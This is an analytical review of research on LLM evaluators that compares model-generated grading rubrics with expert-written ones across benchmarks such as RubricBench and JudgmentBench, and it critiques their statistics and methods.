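Gemini did best with its own criteria, which fits the idea that models have a slight advantage with their own wording. But criteria from the much smaller Qwen model provided nearly half of the improvement, and GPT-5's provided almost three quarters. Gemini may also have written better criteria. Separating the two explanations would require testing the same three sets of criteria with Qwen and GPT-5 as evaluators.

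### Agreement with human ratings

Siro and colleagues report that generated criteria align less well with human judgements, but their paper does not test this. All its correlations with human ratings, including those in the appendix, come from models applying human-written criteria. These are the Spearman correlations without sample outputs, from the lowest model to the highest.

| Dataset | Overall correlation | Correlation on single qualities |
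|---|---|---|
| USR | 0.77 to 0.81 | 0.25 to 0.77 |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.31 to 0.65 | −0.14 to 0.54 |
| SummEval | 0.24 to 0.55 | 0.16 to 0.49 |
| SumPubMed | −0.09 to 0.30 | −0.26 to 0.19 |

The paper's text gives correlations with human scores of about 0.8 to 0.9 for both HelpSteer2 and USR. The HelpSteer2 range can't be right. The passage cites the table of self-consistency under human criteria alongside the human correlations, and most of that table's HelpSteer2 values are between about 0.8 and 0.9. The range therefore seems to describe how well a model's scores agree with each other rather than with human scores.

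The overall figures for USR are also inflated. GPT-4o's overall correlation is 0.81, but its correlations on the six separate qualities range from 0.32 to 0.72 and average 0.51. Pooling scores for different qualities can make the overall correlation higher than any of the separate ones. Suppose people and a model both score texts at random, giving each text 0 or 1 for one quality and 1 to 5 for another. Their scores for each quality are uncorrelated, but pooling all the scores gives a Spearman's rho of about 0.65, because both sides give lower numbers for the first quality. Pooling is the most likely explanation for the USR figures, and it could also have raised the self-consistency correlations under USR's human criteria.

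The correlations on single qualities are the better guide, although each is based on 50 texts and has a standard error of up to about 0.14. Across the five models, they average 0.49 on USR and 0.33 on SummEval. On SumPubMed, most cannot be distinguished from zero.

Newer evaluators do considerably better than the 2024 models when given human criteria. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, gave the original guidelines to a panel of five recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, and averaged their scores. The panel reached a Spearman correlation of 0.73 on the Topical-Chat half of USR, averaged over the separate qualities, and a Kendall correlation of 0.50 on SummEval. The SummEval result is stronger than it looks beside the USR one, because Kendall's tau is usually lower than Spearman's rho. Averaging five models removes some of their noise, so not all of the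 improvement comes from better individual evaluators.

Siro and colleagues had the data to compare the two kinds of criteria directly. Nobody rated the USR responses for humour or creativity, so there are no human ratings to compare with the models' scores on those criteria. But people did rate every response for overall quality. One could average each model's scores on its own criteria, average its scores on the human criteria, and see which average correlates better with the overall rating. Until someone does this, GER-Eval leaves open whether model-written criteria make an evaluator agree more or less with human judgements.

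### Why the same word can mean different judgements

GPT-4o decides whether a generated criterion called "coherence" matches the human one by comparing their descriptions, without checking whether a model and a person would give the same text the same score. For example, a summary might have four well-written sentences in a confusing order. A person who thinks of coherence as the organisation of the whole summary might give it a 2, while an evaluator that looks for smooth, grammatical sentences might give it a 4. A description that asks for a clear and logical text could justify either score.

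The meaning of coherence also depends on the task. Siro and colleagues point out that in a dialogue it is mostly about whether a reply fits what came just before, whereas in a summary it is about the structure of the whole text.

Models and people can score differently even when they use the same definition, so a matching criterion name doesn't guarantee matching scores. When the five models scored coherence on HelpSteer2 using the human criterion, their correlations with the human scores ranged from −0.14 to 0.13. On SummEval they ranged from 0.16 to 0.39. Part of the disagreement may come from the human ratings, since there is little to rank when nearly all the replies are coherent.

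An evaluator can understand a criterion and still apply it wrongly. Han and Kim describe a HealthBench criterion that a reply fails if it asks the user for more information. In a trial case, the user had already given all the necessary details, and the reply consisted only of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the reply failed for this reason, but then marked the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna, at its lowest reasoning setting, also passed the reply, so the two evaluators agreed on a wrong verdict. Agreement between evaluators can be just as uninformative on a larger scale. When Han and Kim had a model rewrite the SummEval criteria that their panel disputed most, Krippendorff's alpha among the five evaluators rose from 0.58 to 0.65, but agreement with the experts did not improve.

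Skalnes and colleagues test whether two sets of criteria measure the same qualities without comparing their wording. They have a model edit an answer as little as possible so that it passes every generated criterion, then count how many expert criteria it newly passes. If the two sets measure the same qualities, improving the answer on the generated criteria should also improve it on the expert ones.

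Revising answers to meet model-written criteria mostly didn't help them meet the experts' criteria. Criteria from three models were tested on answers by GPT-5.6-Terra, and only those from Claude Opus 5 led to a statistically significant improvement. With them, the answers gained a net 11 per cent of the expert criteria they had previously failed. Criteria from Qwen3.8-27B led to no improvement, although they had looked moderately good by the usual measures of overlap and correlation. When the model repaired an answer's failure on a single generated criterion, no expert criterion changed from fail to pass in 82 to 87 per cent of cases.

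Damage carried over to the expert criteria much more readily than improvement did. When the model edited answers to fail all the generated criteria, the answers also failed 55 to 70 per cent of the expert criteria they had previously passed. Skalnes and colleagues conclude that generated criteria are more useful for detecting when answers get worse than as a target for improving them. The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated, because an answer bad enough to fail an entire checklist would do badly on almost any other.

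## RubricBench: model-generated criteria against expert checklists

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, March 2026) directly compares model-generated criteria with human-written ones. Each of its 1,147 items has a prompt, two answers, a human verdict on which answer is better, and a yes-or-no checklist that experts wrote for that prompt. Each evaluator picks the better answer with no criteria, with criteria it writes itself, and with the experts' checklist. Later papers often cite the July 2026 conference version, as Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026).

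All seven evaluators in the main comparison were 22 to 28 percentage points more accurate with the experts' criteria than with their own. No other change of criteria covered so far affected accuracy nearly as much, but part of the gap comes from how the team chose the pairs.

### The pairs and the checklists

The answers and human verdicts come from existing preference collections, including HelpSteer3 and RewardBench 2. General chat makes up 37 per cent of the pairs, coding and science 24 per cent each, instruction following 9 per cent and safety 7 per cent.

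Most pairs in such collections are easy, so the team kept only those that met at least one of three conditions. The first was that the prompt had several requirements, some of them unstated. For example, a request to explain blockchain to the user's grandparents implies that the answer should avoid jargon. The second was that the worse answer looked better because it was at least 1.5 times as long, better formatted or more confident in tone. The third was that language models made at least two reasoning errors when they evaluated the pair.

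Two annotators then each independently wrote a checklist for every prompt, without seeing the answers. A senior reviewer merged the two versions, keeping the items on which they agreed. Most checklists have four to six items. The nine annotators were practitioners and doctoral students with experience in evaluating language models, so "expert" doesn't mean a specialist such as a physician. The team also tested some of the safety and reasoning checklists on other answers to make sure that they separated good answers from bad ones, but didn't test the generated checklists this way.

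### Three conditions, seven evaluators

The table shows the percentage of pairs on which each evaluator chose the answer people preferred, as of March 2026. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Evaluator | No criteria | Own criteria | Expert criteria | Gap between own and expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 | 27.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 | 28.3 |
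| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 | 28.3 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 | 24.9 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 | 22.1 |

(The paper prints 27.3 as the gap for GPT-OSS-120B, but its own percentages give 28.3.)

Writing their own criteria helped most of these evaluators only a little. DeepSeek-v3.2 gained 19 points, but it started well below chance, and the other six gained between 1.6 and 6.5 points. Auto-Rubric's criteria, which a model infers from human preferences, helped no more. Gemini-3-Flash scored 56.8 with them and 56.4 with no criteria.

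The gap varied widely with the kind of prompt. For Gemini-3-Flash, it was only 11 points on instruction following, where most of the requirements are written in the prompt, but 66 points on safety. Using its own criteria, the evaluator judged only a quarter of the safety pairs correctly, because those criteria tended to require compliance when the experts wanted a refusal. For example, one prompt requested a graphic, fetishistic description of a real singer. The generated checklist required enough sensory detail, while the experts' checklist required a refusal. Safety is a small part of the benchmark, though, and accounts for about a sixth of this evaluator's overall gap, while chat and coding account for more than 60 per cent.

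### More criteria and more revision

Sampling more checklists, which might have caught criteria the first one missed, did not clearly improve accuracy in these tests. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy went from 48.0 per cent with four checklists to 46.8 with 32, and Gemini-3-Flash stayed between 56.7 and 57.5. Having the model revise its checklist made no real difference either. Gemini-3-Flash went from 58.0 to 58.6 and then 58.2, and GPT-4o-mini from 46.7 to 45.7. With 1,147 pairs, each percentage has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so most of these changes are too small to interpret.

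Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4 per cent with two items picked at random from the experts' checklist, and 85.3 per cent with up to eight. Two expert items therefore helped far more than any number of generated ones.

A model may revise rubrics better when it has outside evidence. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, had GPT-5.1 draft five rubrics for a task and kept the one that best separated a strong model's answers from a weak model's. GPT-5.1 then looked for gaps, partly by writing deliberately poor answers that the current rubric might not penalise, and added criteria to fill them. Finally, the procedure removed criteria that the weak model's answers satisfied clearly more often than the strong model's.

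In October 2026 they reported the rank correlation between scores under these rubrics and scores under expert rubrics, averaged over four benchmarks. It rose from 0.364 for the selected draft to 0.408 after one round of revision and 0.428 after two. Probing with poor answers brought the largest single improvement.

On RubricBench itself, the method scored 59.8 per cent and the five alternatives scored 52.4 to 59.3. Standard errors were nearly two points, so the method was hardly ahead of the best alternative. These percentages exclude pairs whose two answers scored within 0.10 of each other. Those pairs are presumably the hardest to judge, so accuracy on the full set would probably be lower.

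### What the generated checklists leave out

Zhang and colleagues also compared the checklists item by item. They tested Auto-Rubric and four prompting methods that have a model write a checklist.

| Method | Average number of items | Expert items recovered (%) | Generated items with no expert match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3 | 74.1 |
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4 | 54.1 |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4 | 76.2 |
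| OpenRubric | 15.4 | 47.5 | 72.6 |
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8 | 68.7 |

CheckEval recovered the most expert items, probably because it starts from broad criteria that people chose. The other methods missed more than half of the expert items, even when their lists were two or three times as long.

The paper calls the last column the "hallucination rate", which is misleading because a generated item counts as a hallucination if it matches nothing on the experts' list, however sensible it is. The matching rule is also strict. To match, a generated item must accept and reject practically the same answers as the expert one, so a broader version of the same idea doesn't count. The HealthBench tests by Skalnes and colleagues showed how far a strict rule can lower the measured overlap.

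Another measurement in the same paper suggests that most of the unmatched items are reasonable. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how necessary each item was from 1 to 5, where 1 meant irrelevant or invented. It gave a 1 to 17.9 per cent of the model-written items and 10.1 per cent of the experts'. By this measure, the models write more irrelevant or invented criteria than the experts do, but the share is far below the 54 to 76 per cent in the table.

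The recovery figures also have no human baseline. Two people wrote each checklist separately, but the paper doesn't report how many of one person's items the other had also written. If two experts share only 60 per cent of their items, a generator that recovers 54 per cent is doing well.

Human-written rubrics for the same task can differ. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), graders wrote their own rubrics for business cases. The rubrics had 10.7 items on average, and two rubrics for the same case typically differed by 3.6 items. For one case, graders with different rubrics gave scores ranging from 0 to 100 per cent.

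Matching the experts' items does not predict accuracy very well either. RocketEval had the lowest share of unmatched items and Auto-Rubric the highest, yet Gemini-3-Flash scored 56.6 per cent with RocketEval and 56.8 per cent with Auto-Rubric. With DeepSeek-v3.2, CheckEval recovered more expert items than OpenRubric but was four points less accurate. A checklist can include several of the right items and still lack the one that decides between two answers.

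### The savings question

One of the paper's examples shows how a single missing item can reverse the verdict. A user writes "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" without giving an interest rate or saying how often interest is added. One answer asks for the rate and calculates nothing, while the other assumes 3 per cent and works out a figure.

If the 120,000 is a single deposit and interest is added yearly, the final amount is

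120,000 × (1 + r)³⁰

This comes to about 291,000 at 3 per cent and 519,000 at 5 per cent. The second answer uses an invented rate, and the choice of rate changes the result by more than 200,000. The user may also have meant something else, such as the money saved on a loan.

The experts' checklist requires an answer to point out the missing information, ask the user for it, and avoid a specific calculation based on guesses. Only the first answer does this, so it wins, matching the verdict in the dataset. The model-generated checklist requires the calculation to be correct given the assumed rate. The second answer passes, and the first fails because it contains no number. Checking the arithmetic is reasonable, but this criterion presupposes that the answer should contain a calculation.

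A coding example has the same fault. The user wants Java code that converts database queries from one language to another in "all the cases", which isn't realistic. The experts' checklist requires the answer to state this and say which cases it covers. The generated checklist requires a particular software library the user never mentioned. It also requires full coverage, so an answer that states its limits fails.

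In both examples the model listed what the answer should deliver without checking whether it could be delivered. The experts' position on the savings question is debatable, however. Many users would be happiest with a figure calculated at 3 per cent, a note that the rate was an assumption, and a request for the real one, but that answer would fail the experts' second item. Their checklist depends on a view of how a chatbot should behave, which nobody could derive from the prompt alone, and a model with a different standard will write different criteria.

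### Errors that remain with expert criteria

Even with the experts' checklists, the evaluators chose the wrong answer on 15 to 27 per cent of pairs. Sometimes an evaluator applied an item correctly and then ignored the result. In one case the checklist required a complete replacement for a function in the user's program. The evaluator noted that the second answer didn't provide one, but chose it anyway for its better explanation of the bug.

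In another case, the checklist required the name of a real NFL quarterback and neither answer gave one, so the evaluator counted how many other items each had satisfied. In a third, both answers passed every item, and the evaluator added a consideration of its own to choose between them. The last two cases stem at least partly from the checklists, which have no weights and no rule for ties.

The team had two people judge 100 of the pairs, using either the experts' checklists or ones written by Gemini, to distinguish errors caused by bad criteria from errors in applying them.

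| Who judged | With expert criteria (%) | With generated criteria (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92 | 61 |
| Gemini | 83 | 54 |

People who had to follow the generated checklists did almost as badly as the model. This is the best evidence in the paper that the criteria are at fault, since these people could presumably see what was wrong with an answer that met them. Gemini's mistakes in applying criteria seem to lower its score by a further 7 to 9 points, though with 100 pairs that figure is rough. Nobody judged the pairs without a checklist. If people also score about 92 per cent unaided, the experts' checklists mainly give the model knowledge that people already have, and the generated ones mislead people.

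### The effect of choosing hard pairs

GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-v3.2 scored about 40 per cent without criteria because the team had kept pairs in which the worse answer looks better. Both would do far better than chance on ordinary pairs, so none of these percentages measures general accuracy.

The selection of pairs probably inflates the gap as well as lowering the scores. One of the three conditions kept pairs on which language models had reasoned badly. Evaluators that rely on their own judgement, or on criteria that come from it, should do unusually badly on such pairs, so an outside checklist has more to correct. No condition removed pairs on which human judgement tends to fail. The 22 to 28 points therefore measure how much expert criteria help where models are weak. A developer who adds expert criteria to an ordinary evaluation should expect a smaller gain.

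*Support Vector Rubrics*, from June 2026, suggests how much smaller the gain from expert checklists could be on general benchmarks. On three such benchmarks, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 87.0 per cent with no criteria and 78.5 per cent with criteria it wrote itself. These benchmarks have no expert checklists, but adding them could raise the 87.0 per cent average by at most 13 points.

People also seem fairly satisfied with generated criteria when the material wasn't chosen to be misleading. In the business study, from July 2026, graders wrote their own rubrics and scored the answers before reviewing the model's rubrics and scores. They rated the model's rubrics acceptable or mainly acceptable every time, and its scores 96 per cent of the time. But approving a reasonable-looking list is much easier than writing one, and would not reveal a missing item like the one that decided the savings question.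 The correlation between the automated and human scores was only 0.54.

### Results since March 2026

*Support Vector Rubrics* also repeated the first two conditions of RubricBench in June 2026, with several newer evaluators.

| Evaluator | No criteria | Own criteria |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 56.1 | 51.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 55.3 | 53.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 55.2 | 59.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 57.9 | 60.1 |
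| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.5 | 64.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 63.7 | 57.6 |

Using their own criteria helped three evaluators and hurt four, and the average score was about 58 per cent with or without them. This casts doubt on the March finding that an evaluator's own criteria consistently improve its score. GPT-4o-mini's results show that the finding was fragile. Without criteria, the model scored 40.2 per cent in March and 56.1 per cent in June, on the same pairs and with nearly the same published prompt. The two tests may have differed in whether evaluators reasoned before giving a verdict. Zhang and colleagues say that theirs did not, although the prompt in their appendix asks for reasoning.

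The gap between a model's own criteria and expert criteria persisted in the one case the newer paper measured. In June, GPT-OSS-120B scored 83.1 per cent with the experts' checklists, 24 points more than with its own. The newest evaluators in the table are from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and current models may well do better.

The same paper reports that criteria learned from human preferences work almost as well as the experts' checklists. A model wrote a bank of about 1,000 criteria by comparing preferred and rejected answers in HelpSteer3. For each prompt, a small network picks six of them and gives them different weights. With these criteria, GPT-OSS-120B reached 82.8 per cent, almost the same as with the experts' checklists. Four other evaluators using the same bank scored between 77 and 82 per cent.

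The criteria's weights mattered more than their wording. Accuracy fell to 64.3 per cent when all six criteria counted equally, but the most important criterion alone gave 81.5 per cent. This suggests that models' main weakness is judging which consideration should decide a given case. The savings question fits this pattern, since both checklists contained sensible criteria but only one included the criterion that mattered.

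Even allowing for the different evaluators, it is still surprising that one criterion from a general bank did better than two that experts wrote for the specific prompt. HelpSteer3 is also one of the sources of RubricBench's pairs. The team removed training examples that shared long runs of words with the benchmarks, but the learned weights could still reflect the habits of the same annotators. In the PReMISE tests, criteria that models inferred from preferences were hardly more accurate than criteria written from a task description. The new result needs to be tested on pairs from a source not used in training.

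The learned criteria and the experts' checklists also led to different mistakes. They disagreed on 27 per cent of pairs, and each was right in about half of those cases. When a user wanted a short, polite email, the experts' checklist favoured a longer one that covered more topics, while the learned criteria correctly favoured the short one. When another user asked the model to polish a self-introduction, the learned criteria favoured a neat list of suggestions over the polished text.

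### Borrowing criteria from similar questions

A model that doesn't know what experts care about could use the rubrics they wrote for similar questions. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, March 2026) tested this on HealthBench, where physicians wrote a separate rubric for each medical conversation. For a new question, the method finds the 20 most similar questions in a training set and puts them, with the physicians' rubrics, into the prompt as examples. A small open model, Qwen3-14B, then writes the new rubric.

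Another model rated how similar the generated criteria were to the physicians', and the ratings were converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Overall similarity was 0.521 with no examples, 0.548 with randomly chosen examples and 0.567 with retrieved ones, so more than half of the improvement came from seeing any physicians' rubrics at all. By a looser measure, the share of the physicians' criteria that the generated criteria missed fell from 56 to 41 per cent, and the share of generated criteria with no counterpart fell from 56 to 42 per cent.

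The rubrics also became more repetitive. For a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgical unit, the model wrote one criterion that rewarded advice to transfer her and another that penalised omitting it, so the same point counted twice.

Dhole and Agichtein then used the same small evaluator to score physicians' answers to 300 questions under both the generated and the physicians' rubrics. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.426 with no examples, 0.466 with random ones and 0.545 with retrieved ones. These correlations show that the two rubrics lead one evaluator to similar scores, but not that the scores match human ratings, because nobody rated the answers. Any mistakes the evaluator makes under both rubrics could also raise the correlation.

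Some of the improvement may come from getting the signs of the points right rather than from medical knowledge. HealthBench rubrics give positive points for good behaviour and negative points for bad, and an answer collects the points of every criterion it meets. In the printed example, the rubric written without examples attaches −5 points to "Avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care", so an answer loses five points for doing the right thing. Five of the rubric's ten criteria have this fault. A perfect answer would gain 17 points and lose 17, for a total of zero.

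Across all 300 questions, rubrics written without examples gave an average score of −0.035, compared with 0.366 under the physicians' rubrics. Adding random examples raised the average to 0.397, which suggests that the model had mainly needed to see how the points work. The printed rubric from the retrieval method has only one such error. The comparison with random examples is therefore the fairest measure of what retrieval itself adds, and there the correlation rose by 0.08.

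Dhole and Agichtein also tested whether the rubrics scored a physician's answer above a deliberately poor one, and the retrieved examples helped there too. But the physicians' answers are an unreliable standard. When Skalnes and colleagues repeated the test in October 2026, even the physicians' own rubrics scored the physician's answer higher only about 60 per cent of the time, partly because the poor answers weren't very poor. A model produces them by writing to fit the rubric of an unrelated question, and capable models still answer the original question reasonably well. The larger models that Skalnes and colleagues tried typically lost only about a tenth of the expert criteria they had met before.

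Retrieval also requires expert rubrics for similar questions. HealthBench has thousands, so the method is practical for extending an existing collection. A developer in a new field would first have to pay experts to write some.

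## JudgmentBench: expert rubrics against direct comparison

Paying experts to write rubrics only makes sense if the rubrics pick out the better answers. Several of the experiments above assumed they do, scoring generated criteria by how closely they matched an expert's. Testing this assumption requires a standard other than the rubric. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had lawyers judge legal work both by rubric and by direct comparison, then tested both methods against differences in quality that the team had built into the texts. The rubrics did little better than chance. Direct comparison did clearly better, though much of its lead may come from the length of the answers.

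Legal work is hard to judge with written criteria. Guha (2026) argues that it is often better or worse rather than right or wrong, and that experts may reasonably disagree about which of two answers is better. Guha's benchmark, LegalBench2, therefore ranks answers by pairwise preferences.

### Thirty legal tasks at three levels of quality

The tasks come from BigLaw Bench, a private collection that the legal AI company Harvey compiled in 2024. Sixteen concern transactions, such as revising an indemnification clause in the client's favour, and 14 concern litigation, such as drafting replies to a summary judgment brief. Legal experts wrote a rubric for each task, and other legal experts reviewed it. Each rubric has 2 to 26 criteria. Responses earn points for substance, structure and style, and lose points for faults such as invented facts.

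Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the answers. Each prompt asked for a single level, "excellent", "good" or "intermediate", across six qualities (analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgement and nuance). The model wrote 50 versions per level for each task. A "better" answer here is therefore one written under a more demanding prompt. An attorney with over 30 years' experience found the differences realistic, and GPT-5.4 picked the higher-level answer in 69 of 100 excellent-good pairs and 67 of 100 good-intermediate pairs. The team chose not to use methods that produced more obvious differences, because they would have made comparison too easy.

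Fifty-one lawyers with a median of ten years' experience took part. For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each of the three levels and either scored them with the rubric or compared them in pairs. The lawyers switched methods from one task to the next, so nobody judged the same task both ways. They produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

### Results for lawyers and models

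The win rate is the share of pairs in which the higher-level answer was preferred or scored higher. It was 0.669 for comparison and 0.542 for rubrics, a difference of 0.127 (95 per cent interval 0.067 to 0.186). Comparison was also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes per judgement, against 4.7 for rubrics.

The paper's abstract reports a much larger gap, with a rank correlation with the intended order of 0.908 for comparison and 0.150 for rubrics. These correlations pool judgements from about 17 lawyers per task. If 17 lawyers independently pick the better answer with probability 0.669, the majority will be right about 93 per cent of the time, so pooling turns a modest individual success rate into a nearly perfect ranking. Pooling helped the rubrics much less, as average rubric scores put any two levels in the right order on only 53 to 60 per cent of tasks.

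All eight LLM evaluators also had a higher win rate when comparing. The table shows the lawyers and five of the models.

| Evaluator | Rubric | Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.465 | 0.890 | 0.425 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.446 | 0.852 | 0.406 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.533 | 0.820 | 0.287 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.449 | 0.702 | 0.254 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.427 | 0.599 | 0.172 |
| Lawyers | 0.542 | 0.669 | 0.127 |

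Four of these five models did worse than chance with the rubrics. The test only measures whether a judge can tell which prompt produced an answer, so the models' high rates with direct comparison don't make them better judges than the lawyers. Always choosing the longer answer would score about 0.99.

### How ties count

Lawyers who compared two answers had to choose one, whereas two answers can get the same rubric score. Yang and colleagues counted such a tie as half a success. This treats the methods equally on average, because a lawyer who sees no difference and guesses will also be right half the time. Comparing also lets a lawyer act on a slight preference, but that is a real advantage of the method, not an unfairness in the scoring.

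Ties do pull the rubric figure towards 0.5. If a fifth of the rubric pairs had tied, the rubrics would have been right on about 55 per cent of the rest. To explain the whole gap between 0.669 and 0.542, however, three quarters of the pairs would have to tie:

0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.669 = 0.542

That is implausible, because total scores varied widely and two thirds of the rubrics had at least ten criteria.

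### Which criteria separate better from worse

Yang and colleagues compared the lawyers' scores for answers from different levels on each criterion that awards points, and ties were common.

| Levels compared | Better answer got more points (%) | Same points (%) | Better answer got fewer points (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and good | 13.3 | 75.7 | 11.1 |
| Good and intermediate | 13.1 | 75.2 | 11.7 |
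| Excellent and intermediate | 14.1 | 75.4 | 10.5 |

Even between excellent and intermediate answers, when the two scored differently on a criterion, the better one scored higher only 57 per cent of the time. Some of this is probably noise, because the scores compared came from different lawyers, who may apply the same criterion differently.

A rubric can rank answers badly even if all its criteria are sensible. Suppose two memos explain when selling a company would trigger a clause in one of its contracts.

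| Criterion | Points available | Memo A | Memo B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the clause | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| States the notice period | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Presents the findings in a table | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Notices that an internal reorganisation would also trigger the clause | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 4 |

Memo A also advises the client what to do first, which no criterion covers. Most lawyers would presumably prefer memo A, but memo B wins under the rubric. Both memos meet the first two criteria, so these can't affect the ranking, and the table counts for twice as much as the legal insight.

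JudgmentBench shows signs of all these faults. The many ties mean that most criteria rarely separate two answers. As for omissions, the team checked 84 criteria from five of the rubrics and found that 67 matched one of the six qualities in the prompt, and most of those matched completeness. A rubric like that would give little credit for better judgement or nuance.

Weights mattered most for GPT-5.4. On average, it awarded intermediate, good and excellent answers 9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 points, which is the intended order. But it also deducted 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0 points, leaving the excellent answers with the lowest net score. Without deductions, the share of tasks on which excellent answers outscored intermediate ones rose from 37 to 83 per cent. For the lawyers it rose only from 57 to 63 per cent, so deductions don't explain their results. GPT-5.4's deductions may also have been justified. Longer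 answers have more room for mistakes, and if the "excellent" ones contained more of them, the rubric scores reflected errors that the quality labels don't account for.

### How far the lawyers agreed

A lawyer's choice between two levels matched the majority of the other lawyers on that task 66.2 per cent of the time (interval 61.8 to 70.7). Two lawyers picked at random agreed 55.3 per cent of the time. That is almost exactly what one would expect if they chose independently and each had a 0.669 chance of favouring the higher level:

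0.669² + 0.331² = 0.557

So the lawyers tended to prefer the answer from the higher quality level, but these figures show no agreement beyond that. They can't show much more, because the lawyers nearly always read different versions of the answers, and their comparisons overlapped on the same two texts only three times. Rubric scores overlapped on the same answer 206 times, with a moderate reliability of 0.442. That figure isn't comparable with those for direct comparison, because it measures agreement on identical answers and they measure agreement only on quality levels.

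### Length

The higher-level answer was longer in 99.3 per cent of the comparisons, and excellent answers were typically twice as long as intermediate ones. To test the effect of length, Yang and colleagues had 12 of the lawyers repeat 300 comparisons after reversing the difference in length. For example, if the excellent answer had 2,000 words and the weaker one 1,000, the model rewrote the weaker one to about 3,000. The excellent answers' win rate fell from 70.3 to 43.7 per cent.

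The team split the original advantage into a part associated with length, L, and a remainder, Q:

before = 0.5 + Q + L

after = 0.5 + Q − L

This gives L = 0.133 and Q = 0.070, so about two thirds of the advantage was associated with length. Between answers of equal length, the excellent one would win an estimated 57 per cent of the time, not far above the 54 per cent that lawyers reached with rubrics. This comparison is rough, because the 57 per cent comes from a subset of the pairs and length may have raised the rubric scores too. The formula also assumes that the rewriting reversed the effect of length and changed nothing else, but a model that triples an answer's length may well add useful analysis. If the lawyers had simply picked the longer text, their original win rate would have been close to 99 per cent.

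The results from the most experienced lawyers are another reason for caution about the quality labels. The seven lawyers with at least 20 years' practice had a win rate of only 0.557 when comparing and 0.506 with rubrics. Perhaps long answers impressed them less, or they valued qualities the prompt didn't vary. With so few lawyers, the result could also be due to chance.

### CalibratedRubric: dropping the contested criteria

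If some criteria in an expert rubric are hard to apply, one remedy is to remove them. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, do this without human ratings, by dropping the criteria on which LLM evaluators disagree. Several evaluators apply each criterion to a set of answers, and the method estimates how reliably they agree on it:

q = (1 + number of answers on which all evaluators agree) / (2 + number of answers evaluated)

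The estimate q is the mean of a Beta distribution that starts by treating every agreement rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Adding 1 to the number of agreements and 2 to the number of answers keeps small samples from looking too certain. Agreement on three answers out of three gives 0.80, and on 30 out of 30 gives 0.97. The method keeps criteria whose q reaches a threshold, and the evaluators then decide by majority vote whether an answer meets each one. It needs at least three evaluators to give a useful signal.

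On JudgmentBench, Cohen's kappa between the majority vote and the human labels was 0.604 with all the criteria. It rose to 0.661 with a threshold of 0.50 and to 0.743 with the strictest threshold, 0.80.

Kappa rose because the filter removed criteria from the calculation, not because any evaluator changed a verdict. The higher kappa shows that the remaining criteria are easier to agree on, much as HelpSteer2's annotators agreed better after the team discarded the ratings that differed most. It matters how many criteria the filter removed, but Chen and colleagues don't report how many remained on JudgmentBench. On two sets of financial tasks, the same threshold kept 286 of 624 criteria and 81 of 195, less than half each time.

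Agreement among the evaluators also poorly predicted their agreement with people, with a correlation of only 0.127 across JudgmentBench's criteria. The correlation was 0.56 to 0.59 on the financial tasks, but the reference labels there came from a language model. One problem is that the evaluators were more lenient than people. They judged that answers met the legal criteria 56 to 63 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for people. If every evaluator is too lenient on a criterion, they agree with each other and the filter keeps that criterion.

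Dropping contested criteria may also remove the ones that matter most. Evaluators will rarely disagree about whether a memo states the notice period, but they might well disagree about whether its advice is sound. A filter based on agreement would keep the first criterion and drop the second, making the rubric more consistent but a worse measure of good legal work. Rewriting contested criteria, as Han and Kim did, at least keeps what they were meant to measure in the rubric.

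CalibratedRubric's second stage deals with criteria that every answer meets. It estimates how well each criterion distinguishes stronger from weaker answers, gives no weight to those with constant results, and picks a small set that covers the range of ability. On JudgmentBench, criteria chosen this way reproduced the full rubrics' ranking better than randomly chosen ones did (an average rank correlation of 0.315 against 0.205, measured on criteria held out from the selection). But that ranking comes from the same expert rubrics, so the result can't show whether the ranking was right. When Chen and colleagues compared rubric scores across JudgmentBench's three quality levels, the averages rose only from 0.574 to 0.612, and the scores still ordered answers only weakly within individual tasks.

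### Expert rubrics as the standard

JudgmentBench most directly weakens experiments that use an expert rubric as the correct answer. Dhole and Agichtein, for example, measured how closely generated rubrics and their scores matched those of physicians. A generator that reproduced Harvey's rubrics perfectly would do very well on such a test, but its rubrics would rank these legal answers little better than chance.

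The main result of RubricBench is less vulnerable to this problem, because Zhang and colleagues checked their expert checklists against human verdicts, and evaluators using the checklists matched those verdicts on 73 to 85 per cent of pairs. The materials probably explain much of the contrast with JudgmentBench, since a rubric can catch a missing requirement but still rank three competent memos poorly. RubricBench's team wrote its checklists for pairs in which one answer often had a definite fault, such as answering a question that lacked essential information. Harvey's experts wrote their rubrics two years before Claude Opus 4.6 produced the answers, which differed mainly in depth and thoroughness.

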